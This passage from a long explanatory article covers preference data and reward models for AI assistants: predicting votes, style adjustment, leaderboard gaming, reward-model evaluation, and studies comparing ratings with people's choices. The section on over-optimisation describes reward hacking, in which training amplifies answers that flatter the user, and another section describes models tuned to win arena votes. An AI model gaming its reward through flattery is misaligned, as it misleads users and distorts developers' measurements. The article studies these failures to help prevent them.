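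Prolific tried to predict the winner from the conversations, using features such as length, structure and hedging, along with quality scores from an AI judge. Its predictions were right about 66% of the time, against 50% by chance. They did well when one model was clearly better, but poorly when the two were close. Prolific then tried three ways to improve them:

- It had an AI judge read both conversations and name the winner, in some tests after reading the participant's earlier reasoning. This changed accuracy by about one percentage point.
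- It looked for hidden groups of participants with different preferences. This didn't help.
- It had an AI model explain votes whose outcome it already knew, and turned the explanations into new features, such as whether a model committed to a recommendation. When an AI model scored these features without knowing who had won, they lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

The failure of the new features is a reason to be wary of explanations a model gives when it already knows the result. The explanations here sounded convincing but did not help predict the result.

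The 66% limit has two possible explanations. Participants may choose inconsistently when the options are close, in which case a better predictor won't help much. Or their choices may depend on something stable that Prolific hasn't measured, such as whether an answer fitted a situation the participant never described. Prolific says it can't tell which is right without a repeat study, which it has planned but not yet run.

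By the earlier calculation, if 66% is the ceiling, participants in that study should agree with themselves between 55% and 66% of the time, depending on how their uncertainty is spread across pairs. Agreement clearly above 66% would mean that there is still a stable signal to find. Lower agreement may leave the question open because at 60%, for example, the ceiling could still be as high as 72%.

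Prolific also reports that a single factor explains 65% of the variation in participants' five ratings. The match with 66% is probably a coincidence, though Prolific thinks it probably isn't. The 65% measures how closely one person's ratings of the same pair move together, while the 66% is the share of predictions that were correct, where guessing would get 50%, so there is no obvious reason for the two to be equal.

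Knowing more about participants didn't help predict which model they would prefer, but each participant's way of judging was fairly stable. In about 42% of votes, nearly all the ratings favoured the chosen model. In 41%, only some did and the rest were ties. In 17%, at least one rating went against the overall choice, as when someone trusted one model more but preferred the other. Someone who had judged in a particular way once was about 2.7 times as likely as chance to do so again. Age, country, education and ethnicity explained only about 1% of the differences in how people judged.

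### What raters say they want and what they reward

Stable ratings may still reward something the developer did not intend. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses PRISM data to compare what people say they want from an AI model with what they rate highly. Before using any model, 1,396 participants rated the importance of seven qualities, including factuality, safety, creativity and helpfulness. They then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models to their opening messages, with up to four models answering each message.

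The researchers calculated 12 features from the text of each answer. Seven were meant to measure the qualities in the survey, and the other five measured properties that weren't in the survey, such as length. The researchers compared answers to the same message and adjusted for the model, the position on the screen and the other features. For each feature, the table gives the change in rating, on a 100-point scale, associated with an increase of one standard deviation, which is roughly a typical difference between answers to the same message.

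| Feature | In the survey? | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.6 |
| Relevance to the message | Yes (helpfulness) | +3.7 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | No | -2.1 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.9 |
| Coherence | Yes (fluency) | +1.6 |
| Phrases expressing caution | Yes (safety) | +0.05 |

The five features outside the survey explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven that were meant to match it. But all 12 features, together with the model and position, explained only about a quarter of the variation, so the text measures miss most of what matters to raters.

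Chen and colleagues then asked whether people's ratings reflected the qualities they had called important. The answer depended on how the team measured those qualities. With text features as the measure, participants who gave a quality higher priority did not, on average, give clearly more weight to the matching feature (0.09 points, with a 95% interval from -0.08 to 0.25). The effect was larger, averaging 0.93 points, when the team used other participants' perceptions of each model. People who cared more about factuality, for example, tended to prefer models that others found factual. This effect disappeared when the researchers deliberately matched priorities with the wrong qualities.

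The first result probably doesn't mean that people are ignorant of their own tastes, because the text features were often poor measures. The factuality feature, which counted numbers and capitalised words, was almost unrelated to how factual people found an answer. People did find longer answers more factual, so some may have rewarded length as a sign of the quality they wanted. Part of the difference may also be statistical, because averages over many participants are less noisy than a measurement of one answer.

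So a developer who asks a question like "How important is accuracy to you?" learns little about how much someone will reward length. More specific requests are more informative, since participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. The team detected such requests with simple rules that missed about four in five, so it is hard to say how common they are. Developers could easily ask raters directly whether an answer was too long or too short.

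Personal information still did little to help predict choices. A model that ignored who the rater was put 65.8% of answer pairs in the right order, close to the HUMAINE figure. Adding a person's comments from other conversations improved this by only 0.13 percentage points, while a more flexible model without personal information improved it by 1.11. Participants differed consistently in how much they rewarded length, but half of them had six conversations or fewer, too few to measure those differences well.

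The effect of length also varies between datasets. In HUMAINE, the wordier model was slightly less likely to win, after adjusting for how good each model was overall. This may be because PRISM dates from late 2023 and limited the length of answers. Half of them had no more than 57 words, so a longer answer was often more complete. Newer models tend to write much more, and some HUMAINE participants complained about "walls of text". A developer should therefore measure the effect of length on answers from the current model.

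### Adjusting for style

Public rankings often use statistical control to separate style from the rest of an answer. The usual method adds differences in style to the Bradley–Terry model:

log odds that A is preferred = (rA - rB) + b × (difference in length) + c × (difference in headings)

The first part is the difference between the two models' scores, and b and c measure how much length and headings affect the votes. The analyst can estimate the scores, b and c together because the same model doesn't always write the longer answer, so the analyst can compare a model's results when its answer is longer with its results when its answer is shorter.

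Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer. The log odds are 0.405. If the votes as a whole give a b of 0.25, length accounts for 0.25 of this and the scores for the other 0.155. The adjusted model therefore predicts that A would win only 54% of comparisons if the answers were equally long. (These numbers are invented.)

The adjustment treats padding and useful content alike. If A's answers are longer because they include an example that users need, it takes away credit that A deserves. It also removes only the effects of features that the analyst measures, so a model can still gain votes through unmeasured ones, such as emojis or a friendly tone. It usually assumes that a feature has the same effect in every conversation. In PRISM, length had a larger effect when the message was long or the topic was controversial, so a single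 adjustment would be too small in some conversations and too large in others.

Prolific tries to go further with what it calls a taste board, which adjusts for length, flattery and unfounded confidence. The adjusted ranking is almost the same as the ordinary one, with a correlation of 0.99, although Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from fifth place to tenth. An AI model scored flattery and confidence, so any errors in its scores carry over into the adjusted ranking.

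An editing test, like the one with em dashes, can show more directly whether raters reward length. An editor shortens an answer without removing any information, and raters compare the two versions. If they prefer the original, they are rewarding length itself.

### Models tuned to win votes

A ranking based on votes gives developers a reason to find out what voters like. A well-known case involves LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena), a public site that ranks models by visitors' votes between answers from two unnamed models. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. But Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version people could download was different. Users noticed that the arena version wrote longer answers with many more emojis.

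LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference between the experimental and downloadable versions clearer, and it published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. It then added the downloadable version, which ranked about 32nd. Adjusting for style had moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth. The two versions may have differed in more than style, but the style-adjusted rank didn't predict how the downloadable version would do.

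Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published a broader critique, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model on the arena before a release and choose which to make public. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. Developers can use such data to train models for the kinds of questions that arena visitors ask.

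Testing many versions of a model and picking the highest score can inflate the result even when no version is better than the others. If 27 equally good versions each have a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. On the arena's scale, a 20-point lead implies a 53% win rate against an equally good model, when the true rate is 50%.

LMArena disputed much of the critique. It replied that any developer could test models before release, and that it was not unfair if some companies submitted more models than others. It also argued that the best of several versions may really be better, so its higher score need not be luck. This is a fair point about choosing between versions, and new votes after a release should gradually correct a lucky score. But this works only if people are voting on the model that the public can use, and the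 score Meta announced for Maverick belonged to a different model.

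## Fitting a reward model and testing it on new answers

Fitting a reward model loses some of the information raters gave, and a reward model that predicts their ratings well can still be a poor guide for training.

### One comparison, one update

To fit a reward model, the developer needs a measure of how badly its current scores predict a recorded comparison. The usual one, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gave to the answer that won:

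loss = -log P(winner preferred) = log(1 + e^(r_loser - r_winner))

The loss is close to zero when the winner already had a much higher score, and it grows as the scores favour the loser.

Suppose the reward model scores the warm letter 0.2 and the three plain sentences 0.5, and a rater prefers the warm letter. These scores imply a 42.6% chance that the warm letter wins, so the loss is 0.85. To reduce the loss, the training program raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, both in proportion to the 57.4% chance that the loser would win. With a step size of 0.5, each score moves by 0.287, to 0.487 and 0.213. The warm letter now has a 56.8% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.57. If the warm letter had already been three points ahead, the same step would have moved each score by only 0.024, because its chance of winning would already have been 95%.

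In a real reward model, a neural network calculates the scores from the text, so adjusting the network to change one letter's score also changes the scores of others. The update may raise the scores of all warm letters or all long ones, and one comparison isn't enough to tell which is right.

Reward models are trained on very few comparisons per answer. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast this with the rankings on LMArena, where 130 AI models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. An answer in a reward model's training set usually appears in only one comparison. If every answer had its own independent score, fitting a single comparison would push the winner's and loser's scores infinitely far apart. A reward model's score for an answer therefore depends almost entirely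 on how that answer resembles others.

### What the formula assumes

Sun and colleagues also list the assumptions under which the Bradley–Terry model describes raters. Each answer to a prompt has one fixed value, the same for everyone. Each rater misjudges each answer's value by some amount and picks the answer that seems better. The difference between the rater's two errors is drawn independently from the same logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) for every rater, prompt and pair. The chance that a rater picks one answer over the other then depends only on the difference between the two answers' values.

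Real raters violate all of these assumptions. Someone who always favours long answers repeats the same error, so 100 of his judgments contain less information than one judgment each from 100 people. Two poems may be harder to compare than two solutions to an equation, even if each pair differs by the same amount in value. Raters may also want different things.

Some versions of the formula let raters differ in reliability. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes several that multiply the score difference by a reliability figure for each rater. With a difference of 0.85, a rater with a figure of 1 prefers the better answer 70% of the time, and a rater with a figure of 0.2 does so only 54% of the time. Fitting these figures gives erratic raters less influence. But each answer still has one score for all raters, so a rater with consistent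 but unusual tastes can get the same low figure as a careless one.

Sun and colleagues argue that a developer who only wants to pick the best answer can drop the logistic curve. The reward model then only has to put answers in the right order, not predict how often A beats B, and stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change the order. Their argument requires raters to be right at least half the time, and more often when the true difference is larger. Raters must still share one set of true values.

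As an alternative, the team trained ordinary classifiers that look at one answer at a time and predict whether it won its comparison. The team then used each reward model to pick the best of 500 answers, in more than 12,000 runs. The classifiers generally picked better answers, although the Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the judgments were wrong. The judgments came from another reward model, with errors added, so the simulated raters all had the same underlying preferences. The experiments therefore don't show which method works better when people's tastes differ.

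### When raters want different things

Suppose people ask an assistant how to arrange a funeral. Answer A lists the steps, and answer B lists the same steps and adds a long paragraph about financial help for families who can't pay. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Raters | Share | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can afford the funeral | 60% | 6 | 5 |
| Can't afford it | 40% | 1 | 9 |
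| Average | | 4.0 | 6.6 |

If everyone picks the answer that is worth more to them, A wins 60% of comparisons. A's fitted score is then 0.41 higher than B's (the natural logarithm of 60/40), and training moves the assistant towards leaving the paragraph out, even though B is worth far more on average. This happens because the comparisons recorded which answer each person preferred, but not how much it mattered to them.

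This analysis goes back to *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgment but that the reward model doesn't see. Its example is a rater's income, which affects how he judges advice to students about a grant for low-income families. The paper proves that with unlimited data, the usual method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines this average over the rival answers the developer sampled, so sampling different rivals can change the ranking.

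The order still matches average value when opinions about every answer vary in the same random way. It can be wrong when one answer matters a lot to a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and they don't conclude that the strongest feelings should always prevail.

The instructions given to raters can also be hidden context. In the HH-RLHF dataset, raters judged some pairs by which answer was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get an assistant to break its safety rules. The model trained on harmlessness scored the unsafe answer higher in 3.7% of cases, the one trained on helpfulness in 52.4%, and the one trained on both in 25.1%. They then built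 a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, and ranked answers by the bottom of the range. This reduced the rate from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

Inconsistent raters can make the problem smaller, because how consistently people choose carries some information about how much they care. If the 60% in the funeral example cared so little that they picked A only 73% of the time, while the others always picked B, A would win 44% of comparisons and B would get the higher score.

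Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out limits on what training methods can achieve with this information. They assumed that each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, with values between 0 and 1, and gives one comparison. If users pick an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99.3% of cases, then for any training method there is some population in which it achieves at most about 40% of the best possible average value. When users are very consistent, the worst case for standard RLHF is at least about twice as bad as for the best method, and it can be much worse if training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. These are worst cases, and typical losses may be far smaller.

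*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) shows that a developer can recover the order of average values by asking each person about the same pair several times. Somebody who picks A in 11 of 15 repeats presumably cares less than somebody who picks it every time. The number of repeats needed grows only logarithmically as the developer tries to detect smaller differences in average value. But the proof assumes that repeats are independent, when in fact people remember what they chose. It also assumes that everyone is equally consistent about a difference of a given size. Repeats are also scarce in practice. The LMArena data from January 2024 averaged fewer than three votes per user across all pairs.

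Developers have simpler options. They can ask raters how much the difference matters, as Wang and colleagues did for HelpSteer2-Preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to numerical ratings recovers the average value if the numbers reflect what answers are worth to people. Better still, developers can put the context in the prompt, so that the reward model can learn to prefer B for the family that can't pay and A for others.

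### Held-out comparisons and benchmarks

The easiest test of a reward model is its accuracy on held-out comparisons. The developer sets some comparisons aside before training and counts how often the model gives the higher score to the answer the rater preferred. It makes sense to set aside whole prompts and, if possible, all the judgments of some raters, so that the test covers new requests and new people.

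A reward model can do well on this test without being able to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 reward models with votes from LMArena. On difficult prompts, the best model matched 66.6% of the votes. A baseline called "NaiveVerbosityModel", which presumably just prefers the longer answer, matched 59.8% and beat five of the 13. The same baseline scored 46% at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, slightly worse than guessing.

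Benchmarks are harder because they can include traps. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model scores four answers and earns a point only if it gives the one right answer the highest score, so guessing would get 25%. These prompts test factual accuracy, maths, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Other prompts have several right answers. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, the reward model should score "red" and "green" well above any wrong answer and give them similar scores.

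Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 (Malik et al., 2025) than on the original RewardBench. The best model in the paper scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on following precise instructions. Malik and colleagues mostly determined the right answers with programs, AI judges and manual checks instead of asking people which answer they liked. A reward model that has learned its raters' mistakes can therefore do well on held-out comparisons from those raters but badly on RewardBench 2.

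### Putting the reward model to use

The hardest test is to use the reward model and see whether the assistant's answers improve. The method that takes less compute is best-of-N sampling, in which the assistant writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question in seven test sets. The models' RewardBench 2 scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87.

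Benchmark scores predicted the results of training much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same assistant, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a comparable assistant trained directly on the comparisons. But some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, because the team had built them from a different language model than the assistant. A high benchmark score therefore guarantees little about the results of training, though a low score is still a warning. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a good reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the highest-scoring reward model.

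*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found even weaker links between tests of how well reward models fit individual users and the results of training. The rank correlations were 0.03 and 0.14 for two older sets of preferences, and only 0.37 for the paper's own benchmark. These values are consistent with a ranking of just six reward models. If so, even 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

Frick and colleagues went further than these studies and asked people to judge the trained assistants. They generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then used each of nine reward models to pick better and worse answers. They trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's picks and entered the nine copies in LMArena, where visitors cast 12,190 blind votes on them and three unmodified models. The unmodified Llama scored 1178.

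| Reward model | Agreement with votes on hard prompts | Accuracy in identifying correct answers | Arena score of the trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
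| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |

The best copy would beat the untouched Llama in about 55% of votes. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the untouched Llama, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance, so training with those reward models produced no detectable improvement in the votes.

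A reward model's accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor of the final scores. Its accuracy in identifying correct answers predicted them less well, and maths was the most useful subject. Its ability to rank whole AI models in the same order as voters was almost no help in predicting them. Skywork-Gemma-2-27B was among the best at this ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.95 on hard prompts, but the copy of Llama trained with it was among the worst.

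A reward model's scores in its weakest categories also predicted the result better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because an assistant in training can exploit any weak spot. These correlations are very uncertain because they are based on only nine reward models. The correlation between the table's first and last columns of figures is 0.71, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9.

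The study's final measure was again a blind vote, on the same site that had supplied the votes for measuring accuracy. The study is therefore good evidence that a reward model that predicts votes can help an assistant win votes. It doesn't test whether people would choose the better-rated assistant for their own work, or whether its answers helped them.

### Accurate scores that teach slowly

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain part of the gap between accuracy and training results. During reinforcement learning, the assistant writes several answers, and the algorithm makes those with above-average scores more likely. If three answers score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, their order may be perfect, but the algorithm will change the assistant very little. Scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 lead to much larger changes. Getting the order right may therefore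 be enough for best-of-N sampling, as Sun and colleagues argue, but efficient training also requires scores that are far enough apart.

To show this, Razin and colleagues treated an existing reward model's scores as people's true preferences. They squeezed those scores together without changing their order, then used them to train a small language model. This perfectly accurate reward model improved the language model more slowly than several inaccurate ones did. Across the reward models in the experiment, the spread of scores correlated at 0.83 with the true improvement after one pass through the prompts, while accuracy on the language model's own answers correlated at -0.28. There were only a few reward models, and the researchers had designed one to break the link between accuracy and improvement, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. A measure that combined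 accuracy and spread had the highest correlation, 0.94.

It also matters whose answers the developer uses to measure accuracy. Two of the reward models differed only in where their training comparisons came from:

| Source of training comparisons | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers | Accuracy on the assistant's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| The assistant | 63.0% | 66.0% |

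The first reward model would do better in a test on UltraFeedback, but the second is better at judging the answers it will score in training. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like the first worked poorly for training language models.

### When training finds the errors

A reward model that is accurate on the assistant's current answers can still fail later, because training changes the answers. In over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, the reward model's scores keep rising while the quality they are meant to measure levels off or falls.

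Ordinary random errors don't have to cause this. Suppose the errors in a reward model's scores are as large as the real differences in quality, and both follow a normal distribution. The model then ranks 75% of pairs correctly, and when it picks the best of several answers, half of the gain in score reflects a real gain in quality. Rare but large errors are more dangerous. Imagine that one in 1,000 of the assistant's answers ends by praising the user's intelligence, and that the reward model overrates these answers by 10 points and gives all other answers the same score.

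- **In a held-out test**, a praising answer appears in only 0.2% of pairs, so the error hardly affects accuracy.
- **In best-of-16 sampling**, at least one appears for 1.6% of prompts, and the reward model picks it every time.
- **In training**, the algorithm makes praise more likely, sees more of it in the next batch and rewards it again.

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how far this goes. In theory, training to convergence with the penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/λ), where λ is the penalty's weight. With a λ of 1, praising answers grow from 0.1% to 96% of the total. With a λ of 2, they grow to only 13%, but the heavier penalty also limits real improvements.

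In Razin and colleagues' experiments, long training with an imperfect reward model made true quality level off sooner and sometimes fall. Meta ran into over-optimisation in practice when it trained a model to earn heart reactions. Developers commonly stop training after a few passes through the prompts. They can also have raters compare each new version of the assistant with the last one, without knowing which is which, and stop when the reward model's score rises but the new version's share of wins does not. Developers can then train the next reward model on these comparisons, so that it learns to score the assistant's praise lower if raters dislike it.

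This works only for errors that the raters don't share. If they also rate the praise highly, the new version will win more comparisons as its score rises, and the developer won't notice the error.

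## Testing ratings against what people choose

To find errors that raters share, a developer has to compare the ratings with other evidence, most directly with what people choose when they have to live with the result.

### What a sound test needs

To test whether ratings of letters predict which letter people send, a developer needs the same people to rate the drafts and choose between them. If contractors rate the drafts and the letter writers choose, a mismatch may mean only that the contractors have different tastes. Each person rates two drafts of a letter they have to write, then sends one several days later. Without the delay, someone who has just called one draft better may send it to be consistent.

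The choice needs a real consequence, such as sending the letter, waiting for a reply or paying. People should also know as much about the source when they choose as they would in real use. To test whether hiding the source makes ratings worse at predicting choices, the developer can hide it from a random half of the raters, then reveal it to everyone before they choose.

The developer should count how many people send the draft they rated higher, because the totals for ratings and choices can match even when the two are unrelated. For example, if 60% of people rate the warm draft higher and 60% send it, but ratings and choices are unrelated, only 52% of people would send the draft they had rated higher (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

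A test needs about 194 independent choices to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true choice share of 60% from an even split at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 783 if the true share is 55%. Repeated choices by the same person add less information than choices by different people, as is also true of ratings.

Votes on public ranking sites don't meet these conditions. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that visitors to Chatbot Arena don't choose which models they compare. They also have both answers before they vote, so the vote doesn't affect what they get. Showdown's votes come closer to a choice, since users have to continue from the answer they prefer.

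### Choosing a person but rating AI higher

Four studies of empathy come closer still. The first, in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), asked 152 people to imagine 20 painful situations, such as going to tell their father how much they cared about him and learning on arrival that he had died in his sleep. For each situation, participants picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and received a reply from that source. Five research assistants had written the human replies, and GPT-4o had written the others. Participants then rated the reply on seven-point scales, for example on whether it made them feel cared for.

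The second study repeated this with students. The third used better human replies, some written by trained crisis responders, and included happy situations. In the fourth, people described six experiences of their own and chose who should reply to each. They knew they would later get real replies to two of the six, from the sources they had chosen.

| Study | Participants | Chose the human | AI replies rated higher by |
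|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined situations | 152 | 57.1% | 0.89 points |
| The same, with students | 196 | 57.8% | 0.83 points |
| Better human replies | 195 | 62.1% | 0.18 points |
| Participants' own experiences | 148 | 58.4% | 0.26 points |

The first study's rating combines six questions, while the other studies use ratings of empathy. In the last three studies, questions about feeling heard gave almost the same differences as the empathy ratings.

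Chance is very unlikely to explain the preference for humans (p < 0.001 in every study). Judging by the margin of error, the 3,040 choices in the first study provided as much information as about 1,400 independent ones, far more than the test needed. But the preference was mild. In the fourth study, 48% of people picked a human most of the time, 26% picked AI most of the time and the rest split their choices evenly. People lost nothing by picking either deck, so some may have tried both out of curiosity.

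Participants always knew the source when they rated a reply, so the ratings already included any penalty for an AI label. AI replies still received higher ratings. A hidden source therefore can't explain why people's choices didn't match their ratings.

A more serious problem is that people rated only the replies they had chosen to receive. Suppose a man faces four practical problems and six bereavements. The table shows how he would rate each reply if he saw both. The numbers are invented.

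| Situation | AI reply | Human reply | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four practical problems | 6 | 5 | AI |
| Six bereavements | 4 | 5 | Human |

He picks humans 60% of the time, but his average rating is 6 for the AI replies he receives and 5 for the human ones. This resembles the published result, even though he always picks the reply he would rate higher. Average ratings and choice shares can therefore conflict even when each person's ratings predict their choices perfectly.

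Other evidence makes it unlikely that this explains everything. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people compared AI replies with human ones across four experiments. They did not first pick a source, and they preferred the AI replies even when they knew who had written them. Wenger and colleagues took the material for their third study from this work. But Ovsyannikova's raters were judging replies to other people. In the third and fourth studies of choice, the AI's lead is small enough that selection could account for all of it. Only 119 people in the fourth study rated one reply of each kind. About 20 others who returned to give ratings had apparently picked the same source every time, so the people with the firmest preferences were left out of the comparison.

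People also chose before they saw any reply, so their choice depended on what they expected from a person or an AI model, while their rating depended on the text they got. Someone who could read both replies and keep one might well keep the AI's. Or people may value a human reply partly because they know somebody took the trouble to write it. The ratings give this second explanation some support. AI replies had no reliable advantage over the better human replies in how connected people felt to the writer or how authentic the reply seemed. In the first study, each extra point of effort people saw in the human replies, relative to the AI ones, was associated with people choosing a human about three percentage points more often. Causation could run in either direction, but the result suggests that asking about effort or connection might predict choices better than asking about empathy.

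The pattern probably extends beyond these four studies. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* reports that people prefer human empathy even in some cases where they rate AI replies higher. For a developer, this means a higher average rating doesn't guarantee that more people will choose the source that earned it. Wenger and colleagues didn't show each participant both replies, so they couldn't measure how often people pick the reply they would rate higher.

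### Paying the same for a story with lower ratings

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) measured how people chose to spend money and time. They had GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the author Jason Brown, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. All 654 participants read the same story, but half believed that Brown had written it and half learned that ChatGPT had.

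The researchers stopped the story in the middle and asked participants how much they would give up to read the ending. Participants could offer up to 50 cents of their bonus and, separately, up to six minutes of copying out text. The researchers would then draw an amount at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much would give up the drawn amount and read the ending. Participants did best by offering the most the ending was worth to them. A lower offer could not reduce the amount drawn, but it could make them miss the ending when they would gladly have given up that amount.

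| Measure | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|
| Ratings of the story | 0.28 standard deviations lower (p < 0.001) |
| Money offered | Differed by 0.2 cents, or 1.1% (p = 0.86) |
| Work offered | Differed by 0.04 minutes, or 1.7% (p = 0.74) |
| Time spent reading | About 2% shorter, not significant |

Participants were partly aware of their own preferences. Afterwards, 36.6% said they would pay more for human writing, and only 1.5% for AI writing. Among those who favoured human writing, the AI label lowered ratings by 0.5 standard deviations but made no clear difference to how much they offered.

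Abel and Johnson conclude that a bias against AI in ratings may not carry over into what people pay. But ratings did predict payment in their data. People who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more, on an average offer of about 18 cents. At that rate, the label's effect on ratings would have lowered the AI group's average offer by about 1.3 cents (0.28 × 4.8). The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 2 cents either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a drop of that size. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 4,000 participants.

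The study is therefore good evidence that the label didn't greatly reduce what people would pay, but it can't distinguish between no effect and the small one that the ratings would predict. The predicted drop is larger, about 2.4 cents, for the people who said they valued human writing more, but there were only about 240 of them, so the margin of error is larger too.

The timing of the offer also matters. Readers midway through a story may want to know how it ends, whoever wrote it, while someone browsing in a bookshop might never open a book with "written by ChatGPT" on the cover. Abel and Johnson note this limitation. They also note that people made their offers in private, whereas some might buy human writing partly so that others see them do it.

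### Why the two results differ

In the empathy studies, people rated AI well but did not choose it more often. In the story experiment, people rated the AI version worse but were not noticeably less willing to give things up for it. If both results hold, average ratings can either overestimate or underestimate how readily people will choose something.

However, the participants who wanted empathy saw "HUMAN" and "AI" side by side and knew nothing else about the replies, while each reader of the story saw one label and had already read half the text. A feature may count for more when people can compare it directly than when they see only one option, as with Hsee's music dictionaries.

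An experiment could test this explanation. Researchers would let some people choose between two unopened stories, one labelled as written by a human and the other as written by AI, and read the one they picked. Other people would receive one of the labelled stories at random and, halfway through, make an offer to read the ending. If labels matter mainly before people start reading, most people should pick the story labelled as human, but the offers for the two endings should be about equal.

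### GPT-4o and GPT-5

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit almost immediately. Some users had lost a model their work depended on. Others missed its personality, and one post that said GPT-4o's warmth had helped its writer through anxiety and depression drew 10,000 upvotes. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-4o would return.

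People who favoured GPT-4o may have preferred its answers, or they may have been attached to a model they knew. An anonymous developer built a website where visitors compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 without knowing which was which. After 5, 10 or 20 rounds, the site showed them which model they had favoured. VentureBeat reports that a slight majority of those who posted their results on social media had favoured GPT-5.

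These results are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users as a whole. Only people who had heard of the site took the test, and only those who wanted to share their results posted them. Someone who had loudly defended GPT-4o might have kept quiet after picking GPT-5. The developer also told both models to write short answers without formatting, because otherwise people could too easily tell them apart. This probably removed some of the GPT-4o style that people missed.

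Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, funded and ran a more careful test. Its 490 paid raters wrote prompts on topics such as personal advice, venting and casual conversation. Surge AI hid the models' names and randomized their positions. Raters preferred GPT-4o in 48% of the 850 conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% ties.

GPT-4o's lead is too small to establish the clear preference that Surge reports. Excluding ties, GPT-4o won about 408 conversations and GPT-5 about 366. If raters had no overall preference, a gap at least this large would appear in about one test in eight. Many raters also judged more than one conversation, which makes the result even less certain. The raters' comments are more informative about how the models differed. They marked GPT-4o down for flattery in 9% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2%, but they judged GPT-4o more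 emotionally intelligent and less robotic.

Users' actual choices look far more lopsided. When OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o for good, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. But that figure is a poor measure of how many people preferred GPT-4o, for several reasons:

- **Most users may not have had the choice.** As The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes, OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers. OpenAI doesn't say whether the 0.1% refers to them or to everyone. If it refers to everyone and one user in 20 pays, the share among those who could choose is 2%.
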